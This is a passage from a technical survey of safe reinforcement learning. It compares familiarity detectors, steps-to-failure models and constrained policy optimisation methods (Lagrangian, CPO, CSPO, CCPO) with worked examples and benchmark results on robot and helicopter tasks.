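Evolution crashed only early in learning, whereas PI-SRL crashed later, as its exploration moved further from the baseline. The difference in the number of crashes might therefore shrink over a longer run. But if the machine is expensive, a crash in the first hundred flights is as bad as one on the four-thousandth.

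In pole-balancing, evolution again had the most failures. PI-SRL's high-noise runs had 126 failures in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 in the remaining 8,000, so the failure rate fell by about half. The reward there favours an upright pole and a centred cart, which drew the known space away from the error states. In the parking task the reward had the opposite effect, because the shortest route passed close to an obstacle. At the high-noise setting, the car averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts. PI-SRL is safest when the behaviour that earns the most reward keeps the agent far from error states, because noise regularly pushes the agent into them when it passes close by.

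These experiments support combining a familiarity check with a safe fallback. They are much weaker evidence about network weights, because the evolutionary agent had neither a check nor a fallback, and nobody tested a network that had both.

### Keeping the memory outside the network

Knowledge of the known space does not have to come from the policy. PI-SRL's risk function uses the states in the case base but not the actions. A designer could therefore keep the list of states, delete the actions and let a neural network choose the controls. The risk function would return the same values, and nobody would need to extract anything from the network's weights.

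García and Fernández's 2015 survey contains further counterexamples. It lists several ways to measure how well an agent knows a state, including counting the agent's visits to it and counting how often the agent has substantially changed its value estimates there. The agent can keep either count in a separate table. (The exploration method R-max also distinguishes known from unknown states, but it assigns unknown states the highest possible value so that the agent seeks them out.) In 2012, García and Fernández also discussed Koppejan and Whiteson's guard, which monitored evolved networks from outside. They objected that such a guard requires strong prior knowledge of the task, which is a much weaker objection than calling it impossible.

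The case base does have an advantage, because when PI-SRL replaces an action, behaviour changes only in states near that case. A network shares its weights across all states, so an update based on one part of a flight can alter the controls in another part that the agent had already mastered. A separate list of visited states would still mark that part as familiar, even though the agent may never have tried the network's new action there.

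The remedy is to check states and actions together. A detector can compare the action the network proposes with the actions the agent took in similar states, and switch to the baseline policy if they differ too much. This adds work and another threshold, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the network's weights.

### Distance, disagreement and surprise

Storing every state is practical for a helicopter with twelve state variables, but distance becomes less useful as the number of variables grows. Two states that differ by 0.1 in each of two variables are 0.14 apart. With the same difference in each of twelve variables, they are 0.35 apart, enough to cross PI-SRL's threshold. The problem is worse for camera images. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a slight change of light that adds 0.05 to every pixel moves the image a distance of 5. A new obstacle that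 changes 16 pixels by 0.8 moves it only 3.2, so the dangerous obstacle is treated as more familiar than the harmless change of light.

Other detectors learn a compact description of normal experience. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, although a flexible autoencoder may reconstruct both well. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that learn from a fixed archive of data. The method adds random noise to a state or action, then uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to estimate the original. A large error suggests that the archive contains little similar data. Because the method scores actions as well as states, it can also detect an unfamiliar action in a familiar state.

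An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data from different random starts or on different samples of it. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful and can differ more where data are scarce. If three models predict the helicopter's next forward speed as 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 metres per second, the variance of their predictions is less than 0.0001. If they predict 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2, the variance is 0.56, and the agent has reason to call the baseline. An ensemble of policy networks can be used in the same way, by comparing the actions they propose. But models with the same design and data can share a mistake, in which case their agreement is not evidence of safety. Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty, are another way to detect unfamiliar states.

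A detector can also predict the next state from the present state and action, then compare the prediction with the state that follows. A large error is a sign of something unfamiliar. Gusts of wind also cause large errors, so the detector must learn how much error is normal.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights by a finished policy, then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered physics. The detectors used only the record of each flight, not the policy's weights. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a moment after the fault scores higher than a moment from the same stretch of a matching normal flight, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The false alarm column gives the share of normal moments that a detector flags when its threshold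 is set low enough to catch 95% of the moments after a fault. Delay is measured at each detector's default threshold, with a maximum of 334 steps.

| Detector | Accuracy | False alarms | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Patterns over a short time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of similar states | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
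| Autoencoder error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |

The other two detectors performed close to chance. No detector was best for every fault. Density worked almost perfectly when the fault shifted the whole range of observations. When the fault delayed the sensor readings, every reading was an ordinary state from a moment earlier, and the highest accuracy of any detector was 0.697.

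Later the same year, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) published a larger study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which tested 15 detectors on six tasks with ten policies for each. Their best detector reached an accuracy of 0.958 and flagged about 13% of normal moments at the 95% setting. It compares a prediction forwards in time with one backwards, adjusts for how surprising each stage of an episode normally is, and averages over the last 20 steps. The backward prediction added no clear benefit, so they recommend the simpler version that only predicts forwards.

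Adjusting for the stage of an episode guards against a common measurement error. Many detectors' scores drift during a normal episode, so a researcher who simply compares scores before and after a fault will credit the detector for that drift. Eight of the 15 detectors appeared to find faults in episodes that had none.

Prediction-based detectors can also miss unfamiliar states, which matters for exploration. A helicopter that drifts steadily away from its target in still air may be far from any state the policy has practised, yet each step of the drift is easy to predict. To catch such cases, Mittag and colleagues added a score for unfamiliar combinations of state and action to their detector. It brought no discernible improvement, perhaps because the faults they tested also disturbed the motion from one step to the next.

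Both studies used finished policies and artificial faults, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that is still exploring. As an agent learns, its behaviour changes, and so does what counts as normal. If the designer keeps refitting the detector to everything the agent does, a dangerous manoeuvre becomes familiar through repetition. PI-SRL's rule of learning only from good episodes is a sensible protection, and it works just as well for a detector used alongside a neural network policy.

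### Warnings that come too late

García and Fernández pointed out in 2015 that most of these methods judge risk from the current state, and by then "it may be too late to react". A helicopter moving at 5 metres per second travels half a metre between two control decisions, which is more than PI-SRL's threshold of 0.3. So it can go from a stored case to well outside the known space in one step, and the baseline then has to deal with its momentum. The 2009 competition showed that even a timely warning is not enough if the fallback cannot recover.

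Accurate detectors can also be slow. When Mittag and colleagues exaggerated the lander's movements, the prediction-error detector had an accuracy of 0.927 but took 297 steps on average to raise the alarm. The detector based on short time windows was slightly less accurate, at 0.899, and took 27 steps. The slow detector's threshold was the highest score it had given on a set of normal flights, so it rarely raised a false alarm but needed very strong evidence to raise any alarm. The slow detector never raised the alarm in the hardest case, a fault that occurred only when the main engine fired.

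Lowering the threshold gives earlier warnings but also more false alarms. In a scheme like PI-SRL, each false alarm switches control to the baseline in a state where the agent could have experimented safely. If there are enough false alarms, the agent is very safe but learns almost nothing.

### Learning how close failure is

An agent could react sooner if it could estimate how many steps it is from failure. *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity* (2019) infers the risk of a new state from its similarity to known risky states, but only in tasks with discrete states. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the number of steps to failure in continuous tasks.

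The steps-to-cost model is a network that learns from the agent's recent episodes. If an episode reaches an unsafe state, the state three steps earlier gets the label 3, the one before it gets 4, and so on. If nothing goes wrong, every state in the episode gets the largest label, 40 or 80 steps depending on the task. The model learns to estimate, for any state, the probability that an unsafe state is 1 to 4 steps ahead, 5 to 8 steps ahead, and so on. The policy receives these 10 or 20 probabilities as inputs in addition to the state. The model gives the policy better information but does not block dangerous actions, which a safety critic might do.

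Mani and colleagues added the model to several existing algorithms. The table shows the results for constrained policy optimisation, a policy gradient method with a limit on cost, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Performance, without → with | Harm during training, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 failures |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate 9% → 47% | Total cost 2,715 → 1,997 |
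| Moving to a goal | Return 6.25 → 11.63 | Cost per 100 steps 1.61 → 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons in order | Return 0.91 → 2.21 | Cost per 100 steps 1.64 → 1.53 |

Performance improved more than safety did. Results varied widely between runs, especially in driving, where the success rate was 47% with a spread of 34 percentage points. The agents also started without a baseline policy, and the steps-to-cost model needs failures to learn from. The robot hand dropped the pen 4,797 times during training, an improvement on 6,667, but that many drops would be acceptable mainly in a simulator.

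One explanation for the better performance is that penalties early in training make agents too cautious. In a small grid world with water hazards, an agent without safety information learned to move back and forth between a few squares near the start. It avoided the water but did not reliably reach its goal. When Mani and colleagues gave the agent the distance to the nearest water, it could tell risky squares from safe ones and learned to reach the goal.

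Another of their experiments challenges the 2012 claim most directly. They trained the steps-to-cost model on the button task, froze it, and attached it to a new agent learning the goal task. The new agent learned faster than one without the model and met its cost limit sooner. Knowledge about danger was transferred between agents even though it was stored in network weights that nobody had inspected.

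However, the model estimates how close a state is to failure, not how familiar it is. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. An agent at the entrance can no longer avoid that state, but the model rates the entrance as safe because the unsafe state lies beyond its prediction horizon. In a state unlike any in its training data, the model still produces a full set of probabilities, with no sign that they are guesses. García and Fernández saw the same defect in network policies, and the model needs a separate check for familiarity.

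## Putting a cost limit into the policy gradient

Constrained policy optimisation, the algorithm to which Mani and colleagues attached their steps-to-cost model, is one of several methods that train a policy to solve a constrained Markov decision process. It has no familiarity check of its own. Nobody has to work out what the network has learned, because the algorithm only needs to estimate whether a change in the weights will raise or lower the return and the cost, and the policy gradient supplies both estimates.

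### The policy gradient

The expected return depends on the weights only through what the agent happens to do, which makes it hard to see how to differentiate it. The way in is to write it as a sum over all possible trajectories, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\,R(\tau)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \theta)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(\tau \mid \theta)$$

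Since the probability of a trajectory is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain the weights. The others vanish from the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The agent can therefore estimate the gradient without knowing how the helicopter responds to its controls. It flies some episodes. For each action, it computes the change in the weights that would make that action more likely, multiplies that change by the episode's return, and averages the results.

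For example, a policy might have one weight and choose between levelling out and holding course with probability 0.5 each. Raising the weight makes levelling out more likely, and the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for levelling out and −0.5 for holding course. If levelling out leads to a return of 10 and holding course to a return of 4, multiplying each return by its gradient gives samples of 5 and −2. Their average is 1.5, so the weight goes up.

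Samples of 5 and −2 scatter widely around 1.5. Practical methods reduce this scatter by subtracting the expected return from each observed return. Here the expected return is 7, and subtracting it makes both samples exactly 1.5. The remainder is the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from state $s$ and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ first. Replacing rewards with costs in these formulas gives the gradient of the expected cost, $\nabla C$, and the cost advantage, $A_C$. An action with a positive cost advantage is expected to lead to more harm than the policy's usual choice.

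The policy explores through the randomness of its own actions, harmful ones included.

### A fixed price on danger

The simplest way to use the cost is to subtract it from the reward with a fixed weight $\lambda$, so that the algorithm maximises $J(\theta) - \lambda C(\theta)$, but choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Language model training often uses a similar fixed weight.

A hypothetical walking robot can learn two gaits. The fast gait earns a return of 100 per episode at a cost of 45, and the slow gait earns 60 at a cost of 10. The designer wants an average cost of at most 25. If each unit of cost is subtracted from the return with weight $\lambda$, the gaits score $100 - 45\lambda$ and $60 - 10\lambda$, which are equal when $\lambda$ is about 1.14. With a smaller $\lambda$ the robot learns the fast gait and breaks the limit, and with a larger one it learns the slow gait and gives up return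 that the limit would have allowed. Using the fast gait in three episodes out of seven would give an average cost of exactly 25 and a return of about 77, but no fixed $\lambda$ makes that mixture score higher than both pure gaits.

Real robots have more than two gaits, but their behavior can still jump when the penalty changes. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1, it learned to collect the reward but incurred huge costs, while with a penalty of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

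*Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021) points out that no one can calculate the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. Suppose a robot may spend at most 25 steps per episode in a danger zone. Choosing a penalty that enforces this limit requires knowing how reward trades off against time in the danger zone among the policies the robot could learn, and nobody knows those policies yet. Even a penalty that suits the final policy does not keep earlier policies within the limit during training.

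### A price that follows the violations

Lagrangian methods let the algorithm find the price. The price becomes a Lagrange multiplier, which goes up while the cost exceeds its limit $b$ and down otherwise. Formally, the method looks for a balance point of

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - b\big)$$

It alternates between two updates, one for the weights and one for the price:

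$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\nabla J - \lambda \nabla C), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (\hat{C} - b)\big)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the average cost measured in the latest batch of episodes, and $\eta$ and $\eta_\lambda$ set the step sizes.

Suppose the walking robot starts with the fast gait and a multiplier of zero. The cost limit is 25 and the multiplier's step size is 0.05. The measured cost is 45, so each update raises the multiplier by 0.05 × (45 − 25) = 1. After two updates the multiplier is 2 and the slow gait is the better choice, but a network cannot change gait in one update. If the change takes five more updates and the cost stays at 45 during them, the multiplier rises to 7.

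Once the robot walks slowly, its cost is 10 and the Lagrange multiplier falls by 0.75 per update. The multiplier takes eight updates to drop below 1.14, during which the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. Then the fast gait scores higher again, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over a cycle may be acceptable, but the robot exceeds the limit for about half of it.

This lag is built into the method. Achiam's thesis explains it using control engineering, where a controller that responds only to accumulated error tends to overshoot. Here, the penalty weight keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit. The thesis adds a term proportional to the present violation, which acts at once and disappears when the violation ends, and a term that responds to how fast the cost is rising. On a four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200, the standard method's cost swung above and below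 the limit throughout training, and the added terms damped the swings.

Starting the multiplier high does not fix the lag. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agent stayed within its cost limit but could lose much of its return. They also argue that the protection would not last, because the multiplier falls while the agent stays within the limit, and the agent may then learn something new. Their four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit under a Lagrangian method until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up.

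### Constrained policy optimisation, step by step

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to avoid the lag by computing a new penalty weight for every update. Each update solves a small optimisation problem that includes the cost limit as a constraint. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose policy search algorithm for constrained problems to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the limit.

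The agent begins by running its present policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of episodes and estimating the reward and cost advantages of the actions it took. It needs to predict how a changed policy $\pi$ would perform, which it cannot know exactly, because the new policy would visit different states. CPO therefore uses a surrogate, an approximate prediction that keeps the states of the old policy and changes only the actions. The surrogate for the expected cost is

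$$C(\pi) \approx C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]$$

and the one for the return has the same form. Both are accurate for small changes and get worse as the policies move apart. So CPO adds a trust region, which limits the average difference between the old and new action probabilities to $\delta$. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.

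For a network with thousands of weights this problem is still too expensive to solve, so CPO simplifies it again. It treats the return and the cost as straight-line functions of the change in weights, $\Delta$, and the divergence as a quadratic one:

$$\max_\Delta\; u^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi_k) - b + v^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

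The vectors $u$ and $v$ are the gradients of return and cost, and the matrix $H$ measures how much each change in the weights alters the action probabilities.

For example, suppose a policy has two weights, and let $u = (1, 1)$, $v = (0, 40)$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Let $H$ be the identity matrix, so that the trust region is a circle of radius 0.141. The current cost is 23 and the limit is 25. Without the constraint, the best step would be (0.1, 0.1), with a predicted cost of 27. The constraint allows the second weight to rise by only 0.05, so CPO increases the first weight until the step reaches the edge of the circle. The resulting step is (0.132, 0.05), with a predicted cost of 25.

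If the current cost is 28, a step of (0.12, −0.075) still lowers the predicted cost to 25 while improving the return. But if the current cost is 35, no step inside the circle is enough, since the lowest predicted cost it allows is about 29.3. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and moves the full radius in the direction that lowers the cost fastest, here (0, −0.141).

Finally, CPO checks the proposed step against the surrogates computed from the sampled episodes and shortens the step until it passes. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by training a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state soon and counting that probability as extra cost.

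In tests of CPO, a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid moved in circles, and the first two also collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the cost close to its limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method overshot or undershot the limit for long stretches of training.

### What the guarantee allows

The guarantee is a bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$C(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s \left| \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \right|$$

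The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage in any state. It measures how much the expected future cost changes if the new policy chooses the action in that state and the old policy chooses every action after it.

The size of the bound depends mostly on the discount factor. A trust region of 0.01 limits the change in the probability of any set of actions to about 7 percentage points, averaged over the states the old policy visits. But each changed action can lead to new states, where further changes add up. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ allows for the worst case, and it equals 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The permitted excess is then $0.1414 \times 0.99 \times 10{,}000\,\epsilon_C$, or about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. These settings are ordinary, and Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran CPO with them in *CSPO*.

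If each unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, even if every step is unsafe. Once $\epsilon_C$ exceeds about 0.07, the bound is above 100 and rules nothing out. Near a hazard, changing one action can easily add several unsafe steps. Because $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, one such state is enough to make the bound useless, even if the agent almost never visits it.

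A useful bound would need a far smaller $\epsilon_C$. Twenty-five unsafe steps, spread evenly over an episode of 1,000, give a discounted total of about 2.5. The bound would rule out more than twice that total only if $\epsilon_C$ were below 0.002.

Smaller steps tighten the bound, but slowly. Cutting the trust region from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the factor from 1,400 to 14, and $\epsilon_C$ should also shrink as the policies become more alike. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 instead reduces the factor to about 13, but a cost 44 steps away then counts for only 1% of its value. For a helicopter that makes ten decisions a second, 44 steps is less than five seconds.

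Achiam and colleagues also derived a stricter update that never breaks the limit if the first policy satisfies it. It allows a change only if the new policy's cost would stay within the limit in the worst case. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.1 and a current cost 1 below the limit, it would permit a divergence of about 0.0000005, roughly 1/20,000 of what the ordinary trust region allows. They judged such steps too small to be practical and adopted the looser version.

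The bound also assumes that CPO solves the surrogate problem exactly, using exact advantages. In practice, CPO uses linear approximations and a limited number of episodes. The bound does not cover recovery steps either, because they occur when the constrained problem has no solution. The theorem gives a reason to expect that small updates will not make the cost jump, but experiments are needed to measure how far the cost differs from the limit.

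### The first common benchmark

Researchers at first tested these algorithms on different tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released a common benchmark, Safety Gym, in 2019. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box among danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and the layout changes every episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route.

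The study compared three constrained algorithms with two unconstrained ones on 18 tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The unconstrained algorithms were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that discourages large changes in action probabilities, and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which is essentially CPO without the cost constraint. The table, from Achiam's thesis, gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO.

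| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every task, while the simpler Lagrangian methods roughly kept to it. This reversed the 2017 result, and Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, acknowledged the contradiction. CPO had kept its surrogate cost within the limit, so the gap between the surrogate and the real cost probably caused the violations. The comparison put CPO at somewhat of a disadvantage because it left out the learned model of upcoming danger that had removed most of the remaining excess in 2017. The researchers also tuned every algorithm by hand and ran each task only three times.

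The Lagrangian methods kept to the cost limit but lost much of the return. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian kept none of the unconstrained return and TRPO-Lagrangian kept about 5%. With returns this low, the robot may have stayed within the limit because it had not learned to walk, which is enough to satisfy most safety limits.

The recent papers use the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, which Ji and colleagues published in 2023. It includes navigation tasks and running tasks in which the agent receives a reward for moving forward and a cost for moving too fast.

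### A correction that depends on steepness

Newer Lagrangian methods are designed to shorten the lag without CPO's heavy computation. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), which Belouadah and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds an immediate correction to the slowly changing Lagrange multiplier. The correction's size depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's weights.

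Let $G = \hat{C} - b$ be the present violation and $\lVert \nabla G \rVert$ its steepness. If the cost were a straight-line function of the weights, the shortest step back to the limit would have length $G / \lVert \nabla G \rVert$. Where the cost is steep, a small step is enough and a larger one overshoots. Where it is flat, the weights have to move further. An ordinary Lagrangian method applies the same price in both places. CSPO replaces it during a violation with

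$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\, \frac{G}{\lVert \nabla G \rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. Take the walking robot again, with a violation of 20 and $\alpha = 0.3$. At a steepness of 2 the correction adds 1.5 to the price, and at a steepness of 10 it adds only 0.06. Taken as a full step, either correction would lower the predicted cost by the same amount, 6, or 30% of the violation.

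The correction disappears once the cost is within the limit, so it does not change which policies count as solutions. Estimates of steepness from a batch of episodes are noisy, so the algorithm smooths them and cuts off extreme values.

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. The table shows the final return, then the final cost, for seven of the tasks. C-TRPO, a 2025 method related to CPO, reshapes the trust region so that, in theory, it contains only safe policies.

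| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,043 / 18.0 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,213 / 18.3 | 5,451 / 15.9 |
| Hopping robot, speed limit | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,597 / 23.2 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 19.3 / 24.8 |
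| Point robot, pressing buttons | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 |
| Car, reaching goals | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 34.8 |

CSPO is the only one of the four methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. Its lead in return is often small. On the four-legged robot, the uncertainty ranges of CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian overlap, and no method really learned to press buttons with the car. On a running task with a two-legged "half-cheetah", C-TRPO earned a higher return than CSPO (2,749 against 2,008) at almost the same cost. Belouadah and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for the two families of task, 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation.

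CPO did better here than in 2019. It exceeded the limit in four of the seven tasks, by 2 to 8 unsafe steps per episode, which is far less than its theoretical bound allows.

A second set of results shows how many epochs, of 20,000 steps each, a method needs to get back under the limit after breaking it. APPO is an earlier method that also adds an immediate correction but ignores steepness, and PID is a version of PPO with the faster-reacting penalty weight from Achiam's thesis.

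| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 |
| Hopping robot, speed limit | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 9.5 |

Most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian comes from correcting the policy immediately, since APPO, which also corrects immediately, recovers about as fast as CSPO and faster on two of these tasks. The steepness of the cost matters more for how much reward the agent keeps while it recovers. CSPO is designed to slow down where the cost is steep, and in the humanoid task it took 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones.

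Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. CSPO had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian when the point robot was reaching goals (66 versus 112), but more when it was pressing buttons (104 versus 83). A recovery time of 3.1 epochs is also long for a physical machine, since with episodes of 1,000 steps it means about 60 episodes with an average cost above the limit.

### Two methods from November 2026

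*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the other half of the cycle, in which the penalty falls after the policy becomes safe and the reward then leads the policy back into danger. The method works with algorithms that learn from stored experience as well as new episodes. For each stored state, it tries small random changes to the policy's action and uses a learned cost estimate to check whether any of them lowers the predicted harm. If one does, the method trains the policy towards that action. This correction has its own multiplier, which rises whenever the search finds a safer action and never falls, so the correction returns at full strength if the policy strays again. The search and correction happen only during training, and the agent still carries out the action its policy chose.

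On a task where a point robot had to reach goals, with a cost limit of 25, the ordinary Lagrangian version of the TD3 algorithm had an average cost of 24.1 over 500 test episodes. The new method reduced that to 9.6, and the return barely changed, from 23.5 to 23.3. But a designer could have got a similar result on this task by giving the ordinary version a lower limit. With a limit of 5, it had an average cost of 4.1 and a return of 22.7.

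Lowering the limit does not work everywhere. For the hopping robot with a limit of 5, the ordinary version's average cost was 390, and Liu and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.5 with a slightly higher return. Their method is therefore mainly useful for enforcing the limit in tasks where the Lagrange multiplier does not settle.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) argue in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that expected cost describes safety only in aggregate and does not show whether the current state or action is leading towards a violation. Their algorithm, CCPO, instead learns a risk value for each state. In its simplest form, this value is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 0.90 if the violation is 10 steps away, 0.37 if it is 100 steps away, and 0 if it never happens.

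CCPO then computes one direction for the weights that raises the return and another that lowers the risk. When the two conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other and combines what is left. Hao and colleagues proved that, if the gradients are exact, a small enough step in the combined direction raises the return and lowers the risk. In practice, CCPO estimates the gradients from samples and a learned risk value.

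The table gives each method's episode violation rate at the end of training on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, followed by its return.

| Robot reaching goals | CCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9% / 23.7 | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.5% / 19.3 |
| Car | 0.5% / 28.6 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 48.5% / 25.8 |
| Four-legged | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 3.3% / 21.9 |
| Racing car | 4.5% / 13.9 | 26.1% / 17.7 | 17.6% / 3.3 |

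The gap is large for the point robot and the car, and CCPO's return was no lower there. With the racing car, its return was somewhat lower than CPO's. These results suggest that a policy can learn more about safety from a signal about the individual state than from a total over the episode. The signal does not guarantee safety, since the risk value comes from a network trained on past violations and can be wrong in a state unlike those in its training data.

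### What a cost limit promises

Cost limits partly address García and Fernández's doubts about network policies. The methods in this section build a safety mechanism into training by following gradients, without extracting any knowledge from the weights, but they control only the average amount of harm.

A limit on average cost still permits occasional episodes with large costs. The TD3 agent's average cost of 24.1 met the limit of 25, but the standard deviation across its test episodes was 22.0, so an episode one standard deviation above the average had about 46 unsafe steps. Limiting rare outcomes instead of the average requires a different objective.

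The average also covers only the conditions of training. The Safety-Gymnasium agents met their limits on random layouts of the same kind as in training. Denser obstacles or motors that respond differently would change the expected cost to a value that the algorithm did not measure during training.

An agent that always meets the limit can still do a lot of damage during training. If it trains for ten million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, with an average cost of exactly 25 per episode throughout, it spends 250,000 steps in unsafe situations.

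A much lower limit would reduce the damage but remove most of the information that crashes provide. At one crash per thousand flights, about 98% of batches of 20 flights contain no crash, so the simple estimate of the cost gradient in those batches is zero. Achiam describes this as a basic limitation of methods that learn only from fresh experience, because they need new accidents to keep learning about accidents. Methods that store past accidents, or learn a model of the environment, can learn more from each one.

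A cost limit also doesn't help an operator judge whether the policy is safe in a particular state. Suppose the helicopter is tilted at 25 degrees in a gust, and the operator has to decide whether to leave the policy in control. Even if the policy's average cost in training was below the limit, it might recover safely from this state or be certain to crash.

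## Training against rare disasters

The update to a Lagrange multiplier depends only on the average cost, so it is the same for a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode and a policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100.

A limit on an average can make erratic behaviour optimal. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) gives an example in which an agent either continues, which earns 1, or stops for good. The designer wants the highest return that does not exceed 1, so the agent should continue once and then stop. But a policy based only on the current state cannot depend on how many times the agent has continued. If the limit applies to the average return, the best such policy continues with a fixed probability, about 0.53 when the discount factor is 0.9. Its return averages 1, but is 0 in 47% of episodes and at least 1.9 in 28%.

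### Measuring the worst outcomes

Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the boundary of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within that fraction. For a return $R$ that varies continuously,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : P(R \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)\right]$$

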